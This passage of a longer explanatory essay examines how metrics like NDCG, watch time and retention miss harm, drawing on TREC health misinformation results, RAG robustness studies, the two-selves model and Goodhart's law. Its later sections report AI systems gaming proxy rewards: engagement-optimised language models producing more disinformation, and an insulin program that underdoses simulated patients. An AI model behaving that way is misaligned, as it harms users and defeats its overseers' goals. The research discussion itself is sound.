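TREC also computed NDCG for the 2022 entries from the usefulness grades alone, so the two kinds of score can be compared on the same lists. The table shows seven entries from a University of Waterloo team, with figures from TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results*. BM25 is a standard formula for matching keywords, and the other entries use language models to reorder the pages it finds.

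| Entry | How it orders pages | NDCG for usefulness | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility | Incorrect pages in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bm25 | Keywords | 0.6385 | 0.1928 | 0.1487 | 20% |
| hm22.mt5 | Relevance to the question | 0.7464 | 0.2838 | 0.1942 | 22% |
| hm22.mdt5 | Same, then compares pages in pairs | 0.7455 | 0.2780 | 0.1894 | 21% |
| hm22.vera_mt5 | Relevance, plus agreement with a predicted answer | 0.7338 | 0.3214 | 0.1159 | 15% |
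| hm22_ref.mt5 | Relevance to the predicted answer | 0.7490 | 0.3276 | 0.1264 | 12% |
| hm22_ref_neg.mdt5 | Relevance to the opposite of the predicted answer | 0.7312 | 0.2388 | 0.2447 | 28% |
| hm22_ref_neg.vera_mdt5 | Same, plus agreement with the opposite answer | 0.6886 | 0.1723 | 0.2988 | 31% |

The averages in the 2022 overview differ slightly, because Clarke and colleagues left out eight topics for which assessors found no harmful pages.

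Two search engines evaluated at TREC, hm22.vera_mt5 and hm22_ref_neg.mdt5, had nearly equal NDCG scores of 0.7338 and 0.7312. But the second had more than twice the harmful compatibility of the first, and nearly three of its top ten pages gave the wrong answer.

The Waterloo team designed its "neg" entries to perform badly. *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024) describes the team's normal entries. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, predicts whether the answer to a question is yes or no and rewrites the question as a statement, such as "WD-40 does not help arthritis". The system then looks for pages that match the statement. The paper omits the "neg" entries, but according to NIST's *Runs*, a list of the submissions, the team made them by inverting GPT-3's answers and ranking pages against the inverted statements.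 GPT-3 was right on 86% of the questions, so on most topics the "neg" entries searched for misinformation.

This is close to the controlled degradation that Thomas and colleagues recommend, and NDCG hardly responds to it. TREC scored the same reranker at 0.7455 on the original questions, so switching to the inverted statements lowered NDCG by 2% while raising harmful compatibility by 29%. The comparison is imperfect because a statement and a question differ in more than their answer. Still, a team that judged by NDCG would replace keyword search with the reranker that was given inverted statements. Even the worst entry in the table, with an NDCG of 0.6886 according to TREC, beats keyword search on NDCG but has twice its harmful compatibility.

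A real improvement in relevance can also bring more harm. From TREC's keyword baseline to the reranker hm22.mt5, NDCG rose from 0.6385 to 0.7464 and harmful compatibility from 0.1487 to 0.1942. The reranker is better at finding pages that address the question, but some of those pages answer it incorrectly. Pradeep and Lin attribute this to training data made up mostly of credible pages, which does little to teach a model to avoid misinformation. Helpful compatibility rose by more than harmful compatibility, so the reranker was probably an improvement overall, but NDCG does not register the increase in harm. In 2021, a similar reranker also raised both scores above those of keyword search.

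A high NDCG doesn't imply more harm, though. In TREC's figures, hm22_ref.mt5 has the highest NDCG in the table and less harm than keyword search. The five entries with an NDCG between 0.73 and 0.75 have harmful compatibilities from 0.116 to 0.245, so among them NDCG is almost useless for predicting harm.

Giving a system the right answers doesn't remove all the harm either. The system behind the "vera" entries estimates whether each page supports a yes or a no, and adds this estimate to the page's relevance score. When Pradeep and Lin gave it the official answers, the best version still had a harmful compatibility of 0.080, a little over half that of keyword search. Presumably the model misclassified some pages.

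### Do wrong results change people's decisions?

Harmful compatibility describes a list of pages, but a page harms a reader only if they believe it. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*. They asked 60 university students to classify each of ten treatments as helpful, not helpful or inconclusive. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical evidence, five of the treatments work and five don't.

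Each student answered about two of the treatments without search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results and could click on as many as they liked. Either eight results were correct and two were wrong, or the reverse. This imbalance was realistic, since an earlier study of a major search engine had found that about 81% of the top ten results on a treatment described it as helpful.

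Without search results, the students answered correctly 43% of the time. With mostly correct results this rose to 65%, and with mostly wrong results it fell to 23%. Pogacar and colleagues also counted harmful decisions, in which a student called a useless treatment helpful or a helpful one useless. These made up 20% of answers when students saw no results and nearly twice that when they saw mostly wrong results. No student who saw mostly wrong results about cinnamon for diabetes answered correctly, compared with half of those who saw no results.

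Students always had two correct pages available, one of them in the top three, but this did not protect them from wrong answers. Knowing about the treatment helped somewhat. Among students who saw mostly wrong results, those who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. With mostly correct results, accuracy was 70% when the first page was correct and 59% when the first two were wrong, but the effect of position was not statistically significant.

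*Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (Abualsaud and Smucker, 2019) returned to the click records from this experiment. Students who opened only one page made a harmful decision 56% of the time if the page was incorrect and 8% of the time if it was correct. Order seemed to matter for students who opened one page of each kind. Of those who opened the correct page second, 56% decided correctly, compared with 28% of those who opened it first. NDCG and compatibility don't account for this, since both give the most weight to whatever comes first. However, the students chose which pages to open, so some may have stopped once they found a page that agreed with them.

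In 22 cases, students saw mostly wrong results and opened none of them, and 55% of their decisions in those cases were harmful. The titles and short extracts on the results page alone may have misled them. If so, that influence would not appear in a record of clicks.

Because the experiment assigned wrong results at random, it is good evidence that they change what people conclude. It is weaker evidence about injuries, since the students were pretending to have the question, nobody took any treatment, and people with a real illness may read more carefully or more hopefully.

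### Harmful pages as sources for AI answers

Many searchers now read a written answer before they see any links. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI Overviews are the first result its 2.5 billion monthly users see, which shifts the work of choosing and checking sources from the user to Google's model. Such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A wrong page can lead the model to write a wrong answer, as well as mislead people who read the page itself.

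In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured this with human-written pages from the TREC track. They gave each model a question alone, with one helpful page, or with one harmful page. The table shows how often the model's answer to a neutrally worded question agreed with the official one.

| Questions and model | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
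|---|---|---|---|
| General health, GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| General health, GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| General health, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |
| COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| COVID-19, GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| COVID-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% |

With one harmful page added, GPT-4.1 went from answering nearly nine in ten general health questions correctly to getting most of them wrong. For these questions, the researchers used the most credible incorrect pages, labelled −2 or −3, and assessors had graded all of them useful or very useful. A developer who tested only the relevance of retrieved pages would count each of these as a success.

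The models did much better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained them harder against misinformation on that subject than on topics like treating pimples with toothpaste. If so, a safety test that used only famous false claims would make a model look more robust than it is.

GPT-4.1's accuracy when given a harmful page also depended on how the user worded the question. It was right 51% of the time when the wording favored the truth and 33% when it favored a false claim, as in "My doctor told me that" followed by the claim.

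A single harmful page is a harsher test than most real searches, which return several sources. Adding a helpful page restored much of the lost accuracy, whichever page came first, and GPT-4.1 was right nearly every time when eight of the ten passages were helpful. The figures for models given no page are rough because there were only 27 general health questions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist harmful pages better. Still, accuracy dropped so much that it is hard to argue that a capable model will notice bad sources by itself.

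Scores for the written answer can miss harmful content too. Manevich, Carmel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi Document Summarization Evaluation in the Presence of Damaging Content* that existing metrics check whether a summary is relevant and consistent with its sources. A summary that accurately repeats the vinegar tip meets both criteria. The paper proposes two additional metrics, one based on shared words and the other on a language model's probabilities, to test whether a summary leaves out the damaging material.

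Accuracy has a different limitation: it counts a result that does not address the question the same as a wrong answer, although only the wrong answer misleads the user. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) used 150 questions from the track and found that search engines answered 50–70% correctly and language models about 80%. Many of the search engines' failures came from results that did not address the question.

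People tend to accept what these systems write. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions using ten ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. They were correct less often when the AI Overview contained a wrong answer, and they opened few pages to check, though they had little reason to because the questions were yes/no.

### Questions without a known answer

The track could label a page as harmful only because its organisers had already decided what the right answer was. Many questions have no such answer. Pogacar and colleagues chose their ten treatments from a list of 249 that included a category for inconclusive evidence, but used none from that category. Cochrane reviews also do not cover personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job or confront a relative.

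A yes-or-no answer can also be too coarse for medicine. If a treatment helps most people but is dangerous with a common heart drug, a page that recommends it to everyone is correct under the track's rules. A page with one correct sentence surrounded by scam treatments is also correct. TREC told assessors to prefer other pages to the second page, which lowers it in the helpful ranking but does not add it to the harmful ranking.

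Applying official answers also takes a lot of time, and in 2021 NIST's assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 topics. Language models could do part of the work. In Pradeep and Lin's later tests, GPT-4 predicted 94% of the 2022 answers correctly, as many as a person who looked them up on Google. But if the model that writes the answer key makes the same mistakes as the system under test, those mistakes will be scored as correct.

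## What clicks, watch time and return visits reveal about welfare

Engineers at a company that runs a video feed have to work out from a log of users' actions alone whether those users are better off, because they have no answer key like the one TREC used for health questions.

### Where behaviour becomes a measure of benefit

Take someone using a short-video app in bed at eleven at night. The app shows a clip, and its servers record that the user watched to the end, didn't press "like" and went on to the next clip. Engineers use many such records to train a model that predicts what each user will do with each clip. The app then ranks clips by a weighted sum of the predictions:

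score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The social network X has published code for its feed that predicts 15 user actions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists likes, replies, reposts and viewing time among them, along with unwelcome actions such as blocks, mutes and reports. Unlike ordinary NDCG, a score that adds up these predictions can include a penalty for the unwelcome ones. But people only block or report things they noticed and disliked, so the penalty misses harmful clips that users enjoy.

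Engineers run an A/B test on a new ranking and keep the version that produces more of the behaviour they want. The logs and predictions may be accurate, and because users are assigned to groups at random, the test can show that the new ranking makes people watch more. These are all findings about behaviour. The team treats behaviour as a measure of benefit when it concludes that the version with more watching is better for users. It makes the same assumption earlier if it sets the ranking's weights by what it thinks each action is worth to the user.

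Revealed preference is economists' term for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *Behavioral advertising and consumer* (2021) describes how this assumption is applied to targeted ads, which get more clicks. People who click and buy are presumed to benefit, so a higher click-through rate counts as evidence that the ads benefit consumers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) objects that the standard metrics treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. People give in to temptation, settle for something acceptable when they are tired, and keep up habits after better options have appeared.

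Clicks are an incomplete measure of welfare even when users choose well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a user who always picks the most useful item on offer, or none, and it still needs separate quantities for engagement and utility. A click shows that the user preferred an item to the others on the list and to leaving, but it does not show by how much, and it gives no information about items the system left out. Suppose a popular song is worth 1 to a listener and an obscure one is worth 10. If the app offers either song alone, the listener plays it, and the log records one play. An app that offers only the popular song therefore gets full engagement while providing a tenth of the possible benefit, and the log does not show the loss.

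Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments, more alike from person to person, and easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore mostly learn the quick reactions. This argument is based on psychology and includes no new measurements, but a formal model shows what would follow if it were right.

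### The two-selves model

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. The researchers assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any failure in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

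In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the user's scrolling. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

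- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes, such as sleeping.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W and gives nothing back. So

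average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a team running feed A is considering two replacements. Feed B is more moreish, while feed C holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

| Feed | p | q | Items the user wanted | Items the user watched | Net benefit |
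|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

A/B tests against feed A would show sessions 73% longer for both feed B and feed C, so the team can't tell B and C apart by average session length. Yet compared with A, B lowers the user's net benefit by 8 and C raises it by 8. Users of feed B are still slightly better off than if they had stayed away, but much worse off than with feed A, so switching to B harms them.

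If the team makes B even more moreish, raising p to about 0.91, the average session grows to 20 items and the user's net benefit falls to zero. If p rises any further, the reflective self stops opening the app. The team would see session length rise steadily until users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to addicts going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

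Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since clips that hook the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q at 0.9. As p rises from 0 to 0.68, the net benefit grows from 10 to 14.7 and the average session lengthens from 10 items to about 12. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the net benefit falls, reaching zero when the average session is 29.5 items. A team that used session length to measure welfare would be right at first but wrong later, and it couldn't tell from its session data when that changed.

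Session length can also be misleading when users have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With W still at 1, two videos worth 6 each give a net benefit of 10, while ten videos worth 1.5 each take five times as long and give a net benefit of 5. The extra searches during the Bing bug were a similar case.

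In the model, engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The feed with the longest sessions then gives users nearly the highest net benefit available. A team that maximises watch time is in effect assuming that its content comes close to meeting these conditions, which may be true for some teams.

Kleinberg and colleagues didn't measure p or q for any real app, so the model shows what can happen, not how often it does. It also leaves out habit formation and assumes the platform chooses what content is available, although creators change what they make to rank higher. The model measures welfare by what the reflective self values, which is a more serious limit for studying harm. Someone who calmly decides to watch ten crash-diet videos, and stops after ten, gets the full net benefit in the model even if the diet makes them ill. The model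 therefore covers time that users would rather not have spent, but not harms that they never connect with the feed.

### Small gains for many and large losses for a few

A/B tests usually compare averages, and an average can rise while some people lose a great deal. Suppose a new ranking makes 99,000 users better off by 1 unit each and 1,000 users worse off by 50 units each. The average gain is (99,000 − 50,000) / 100,000 = 0.49 units per user. Even a test that measured welfare directly would therefore show an improvement, although the new ranking's expected harm is 0.5 units per user.

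Watch time can be more misleading than this, because harmed users may raise the average. Suppose everyone watches for 60 minutes a day. One change to the ranking leads every user to watch for 61.2 minutes. Another has no effect on 99% of users but leads the remaining 1% to watch for three hours. Both changes raise average watch time by 2%. The first is probably harmless, but the second takes two hours a day, perhaps of sleep, from one user in a hundred.

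Engineers could catch the second change by looking at how watch time varies across users as well as at the average. But no breakdown of the results will identify everyone who lost out, because each user sees only one of the two versions. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied in each half of a test. That could mean the change affected nobody, or that 30% of users would be satisfied only with the old version and another 30% only with the new one.

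Comparing groups of users helps when the groups match the problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images. The team wanted to penalise images that people opened and quickly abandoned, which it first defined as views of less than one second that led to no further action. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among what Pinterest calls "non-core" users, apparently its less regular ones. The team found that half a second was a better threshold for these users. After it set a separate threshold for each group, both groups' figures improved.

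The Pinterest team found this loss because it had already sorted users by how they use the app, and the effect happened to differ between those groups. A loss among people recovering from an eating disorder would be much harder to find, because they are probably spread across both groups and Pinterest may not know who they are.

### Do people come back because they are satisfied?

Many companies have responded to the weaknesses of clicks and watch time by measuring behaviour over longer periods. They reason that a user may scroll for longer than intended one night, but won't keep returning to an app they regret using. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Spotify to improve users' long-term satisfaction with podcast recommendations, which it measures by average engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. Waiting 60 days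 for each result would be too slow, so a model predicts the 60-day average from the first days of data and updates its prediction as more arrives. Spotify now uses the method in the system that recommends audio to hundreds of millions of people.

A sixty-day measure is a big improvement on a seven-day test, and is long enough for people to tire of a podcast that only had a good title. But it still measures engagement, and it would miss a listener who loses their savings in the third month by following a podcast's investment advice.

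Pinterest's work shows how a team can find a measure to train on in place of retention. Return visits are rare, come late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation, so Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and tried to predict which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% became that active. A model that combined many decision trees had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signals were useful but far from decisive.

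When the team ranked each user's activity against their own history, more clicking on images was associated with more return visits later. But people click more when the app shows them more images. Once the team divided clicks by the number of images shown and compared this with the user's recent rate, a higher click rate was associated with fewer return visits. Saving images and following chains of related ones were still associated with more return visits. Retention is therefore a better guide than raw clicks, since it favours fewer of the shallow sessions in which people click a lot and save nothing.

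Wang and colleagues describe a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions, faster return visits and higher retention. Users who opened and saved an image from the home feed went on to view another 7.8 pages of the feed on average, compared with 4.45 for users who had only reached the home feed. The median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted over five minutes than for the rest. The researchers note that this evidence is observational. Someone planning a new kitchen will save more, stay longer and come back sooner, whatever the app recommends.

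The A/B tests are stronger evidence. Rewarding recommendations that led people to download or screenshot images later in the session raised "successful sessions" by 0.36%, total time in the app by 0.10% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The two-threshold penalty for abandoned images raised successful sessions by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%. Users also hid and reported fewer images, which is decent evidence that they saw fewer things they disliked.

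Wang and colleagues count a session as successful if it includes at least one action, such as a save, a search or a click. They justify this measure by its correlation with weekly active users and with the number of days on which people use the app. Those are also records of behaviour, so the correlations do not show whether users are glad they came.

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits carry information that session length doesn't. Suppose the value of users' alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With feed A from the table, everyone opens the app. With feed B, only people whose W is below about 1.05 open it, which is 55% of them. Their sessions are 73% longer than with feed A, so a team that looked only at session length would choose B, even though counting visitors would show that nearly half had left. Kleinberg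 and colleagues recommend this kind of check because longer sessions together with fewer users suggest that the content is moreish and not very valuable.

Now suppose that W ranges only from 0.5 to 1, because people have less to do that evening. Everyone opens the app with either feed, so B loses no visitors, but the average net benefit drops from 11.75 with feed A to 5.75 with feed B. People return as long as the app is better than staying away, even if the company could have shown them a much better feed, so retention can only register a harm that is large enough to drive people away.

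Even this assumes that people think before they open the app. If they open it by reflex, more return visits may only mean a stronger habit. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a model in which people generally visit more often when they get more utility from what they see, and gradually stop visiting if the quality stays low. That is reasonable for many users, but a company that relied on it would classify a compulsive user as very satisfied. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that links on other platforms can bring people to an app before the reflective self can refuse. Notifications may well do the same. When Pinterest added its new rewards to the system that ranks notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. That increase could mean that the notifications became more useful or just harder to ignore.

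A company can't distinguish a regretted habit from satisfaction by return visits alone, but some inexpensive measures would help. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the table, users of feed B wanted 10 items and watched 19, while users of feed C wanted 18 and watched 19, so this question separates two feeds that look identical by session length. The company could also interrupt sessions to suggest a break. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, whereas people who were only hooked will tend to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many users switch on break reminders for themselves. They warn against simply minimising regretted time, though, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

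### What choices do reveal

Behavioural data is still useful, and for some decisions it is better than asking people. Companies have orders of magnitude more of it than survey data, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, and it covers people who never answer surveys. Choices can also reflect more thought than survey answers when they cost money. A shopper who pays $400 for a table has thought more about whether they want it than most people think about a satisfaction question.

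Some behaviour, such as returning a product, is fairly direct evidence of regret. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment on 9 million consumers at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. One group saw products ranked to suit their browsing history, and the other saw bestsellers first. People who saw the personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returning furniture is a nuisance, and people do it after seeing the product at home, so a fall in returns is good evidence that more of them got something they wanted.

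Economists can also use people's choices to estimate the monetary value of what they gain. Consumer surplus is the most a person would have paid for something minus the price they did pay. Researchers estimate it by fitting a model to what shoppers look at and buy. If shoppers regularly pass over a chair that costs $20 less because it lacks armrests, armrests must be worth at least $20 to them. Similarly, if they open one more product page, they must expect to gain enough to justify the effort.

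Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, applied this approach to a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Compared with a ranking by bestsellers, personalised rankings led people to search more and buy more. Extra searching can be a good or a bad sign, as the Bing bug showed, and a shop can sell more by steering people towards whatever earns it the most. The researchers therefore used their model to infer what the retailer's algorithm optimised for. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. The researchers suggest that retailers may have a reason to serve consumers well, because satisfied customers come back.

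A company used records of clicks and purchases to rank its products, and by the best available estimate its customers gained, which counts in favour of behavioural data. Consumers also gained in an earlier field experiment. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) estimated that one retailer's recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. Consumers got a third of this, about $19,000, by paying lower prices, and the retailer kept the rest.

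Even in shopping, the gains Donnelly and colleagues found were unevenly distributed, as Uğurel and Yabe note, so the average may again hide people who gained little or nothing. Sellers can also respond to a ranking by changing their prices. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its researchers found personalised rankings may not benefit consumers once pricing algorithms on shopping platforms adjust.

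More fundamentally, consumer surplus can't test revealed preference, because the calculation assumes it. The experiment by Donnelly and colleagues shows directly that people searched and bought more, but we can conclude that they were better off only if their purchases reflect what they want. For furniture that assumption is fairly safe, since people compare prices, take their time and can return a bad purchase. A video feed has no prices or returns, and the user often decides in a second or two. To estimate the surplus from an evening of scrolling, an analyst would have to value the clips by the time people gave up to watch them, and feed B would then look as good as feed C.

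## How optimising a score that omits harm can raise harm

In the two-selves model, feeds B and C have the same average session length, so a team using only that number would have to choose between them at random. Half the time it would pick the feed that is good for users. Optimising a score that omits harm therefore raises harm only if the options with higher scores also tend to be more harmful.

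Optimising a score that omits harm can raise harm because real options, unlike the two mould pages, usually differ in many ways at once. Suppose people click more on health videos with confident titles, and those videos are more often wrong about doses. The errors don't affect clicks, but the videos with the most clicks still contain more of them. If careful doctors happened to write the titles that got the most clicks, choosing videos by clicks would reduce harm instead.

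### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a team has 100 candidate versions of a feed and launches the one with the highest score. Across candidates, score and harm each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between them is r. Harm here is relative to the average candidate, so a negative value means that users are better off than they would be with a typical version. The winner's expected harm follows from two facts:

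1. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51.
2. A candidate with a score of s has an expected harm of r × s.

The winner's expected harm is therefore 2.51 × r standard deviations above average. If r is 0.3, choosing by score raises expected harm by 0.75 standard deviations, and the winner has about a 78% chance of being more harmful than average. Expected harm doesn't change if r is 0, and falls by 0.75 standard deviations if r is −0.3.

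Adding candidates strengthens the effect slowly and, in this example, never changes its direction. The multiplier is 1.54 for the best of 10 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000, so at r = 0.3, harm rises by 0.46 and 1.16 standard deviations respectively.

A similar rule applies when developers train a system to imitate its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, if they define success by a proxy, the gain in what they really want is proportional to the correlation between how good each action is by the proxy and how good it really is. If that correlation is negative, the training gives them less of what they want.

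In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences, and harm rose along with the score. For social media posts, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviours, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The correlation may differ for human readers.

### Goodhart's law

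The best-of-100 calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same however high the score goes. Goodhart's law is a warning against relying on that assumption. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

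Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the winner owes part of its high score to noise, so it is less good than the score suggests. This disappoints the team but doesn't by itself hurt users.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds among ordinary options breaks down among extreme ones.
- Causal: the team changes something that was only associated with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because they are more informative. Making answers longer doesn't make them more informative.
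- Adversarial: other people respond to the score in pursuit of their own aims, as when video makers learn what a ranking rewards.

Extremal failures are easy to miss because score and harm can be negatively correlated overall. Suppose that for 99% of candidate feeds, harm is exactly the negative of the score. The other 1% use a trick that gives them a score of 5 and a harm of 5. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and harm is about −0.6. If a team picks the highest-scoring of 10 candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one uses the trick, and expected harm falls by 0.91. With 100 candidates, that chance is 63%, and a feed that uses the trick almost always has the highest score if there is one, so expected harm rises by 2.25.

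El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. They write the score as the true goal plus a gap, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects options with higher scores. If the goal and the gap are independent and both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving. If the goal has a maximum and very large gaps are fairly common, the goal improves at first, then falls back to where it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when very large gaps are fairly common, a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal justifies selecting no more strictly than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

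Falling back to average wastes the team's effort but doesn't leave users worse off than a random choice would. For users to end up worse off, the gap between the score and the goal has to be related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if very large gaps are most common where the goal is worst, selecting harder on the score can make the outcome worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find a related case in which the highest scores coincide with the lowest possible value of the goal.

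El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever it shows them. The score underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 randomly chosen algorithms, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest score reached 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm for the goal reached 56,539. The gap is partly due to the satisfaction formula, which gives 100,000 points for a perfect match and only about 100 for a miss of 0.1. The researchers don't treat the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

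A medical simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is closer to a case of harm to a user. A program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its reward prioritises cutting the cost of insulin over the patients' health. Under an ordinary dosing policy, this reward correlates with health. When the researchers trained the program to maximise this reward, it gave less insulin, and glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. The health score fell from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). The same pattern appeared in all five test settings, but the researchers chose several of them because earlier work had shown the problem there, so we can't infer from this result how common the problem is.

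The program did much better when Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for reaching situations that were rare under the ordinary policy. Its health score was then −47.6, better than the ordinary policy's and close to the −43.4 it reached when trained directly on health. So optimising a score that leaves out part of what matters can still help patients if the optimisation stays within the range where people have checked the correlation.

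### When safety and the score compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why the correlation assumed in the examples so far might change to users' disadvantage. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a system increases a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so past a certain point, increasing one reduces another.

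Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, from a starting point chosen to keep the numbers simple.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
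|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the midway point, the proxy and total utility rise together, and a team that checked would find a strong positive correlation. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers total utility. The last 0.14-point gain lowers it by 1.86 points, because the system continues to reduce diversity and well-being even when the proxy can barely rise any further.

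In general, if an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can improve the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a measured one. When the proxy is as high as possible, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total utility below any given level, on two conditions. A large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

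The theorem doesn't apply to every omitted harm, because it assumes that more safety always means less of something else. Deleting the vinegar line from a page doesn't make the page less relevant, so maximising NDCG doesn't favour the dangerous version. Sleep does reduce the time spent watching videos. The theorem is a better guide to harms like lost sleep, where preventing the harm uses time, attention or money that could otherwise raise the score.

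It also describes the end result of optimisation, and a team may stop long before reaching it. A change that raises watch time by 1% in an A/B test could fall anywhere in the table. How bad the minimum is also matters, since a poor film recommendation wastes an evening at worst, while bad medical advice can do far more harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two ways to avoid this result. The first is to require the system to keep the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain for the person. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it includes whatever currently gives the person the most benefit for the resources used. This works if the system changes things slowly and never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. If the system can make such wasteful reductions,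 a small gain in the proxy could come with an enormous loss for the person, and the only way to rule that out is to switch the system off immediately.

### Creators who respond with clickbait

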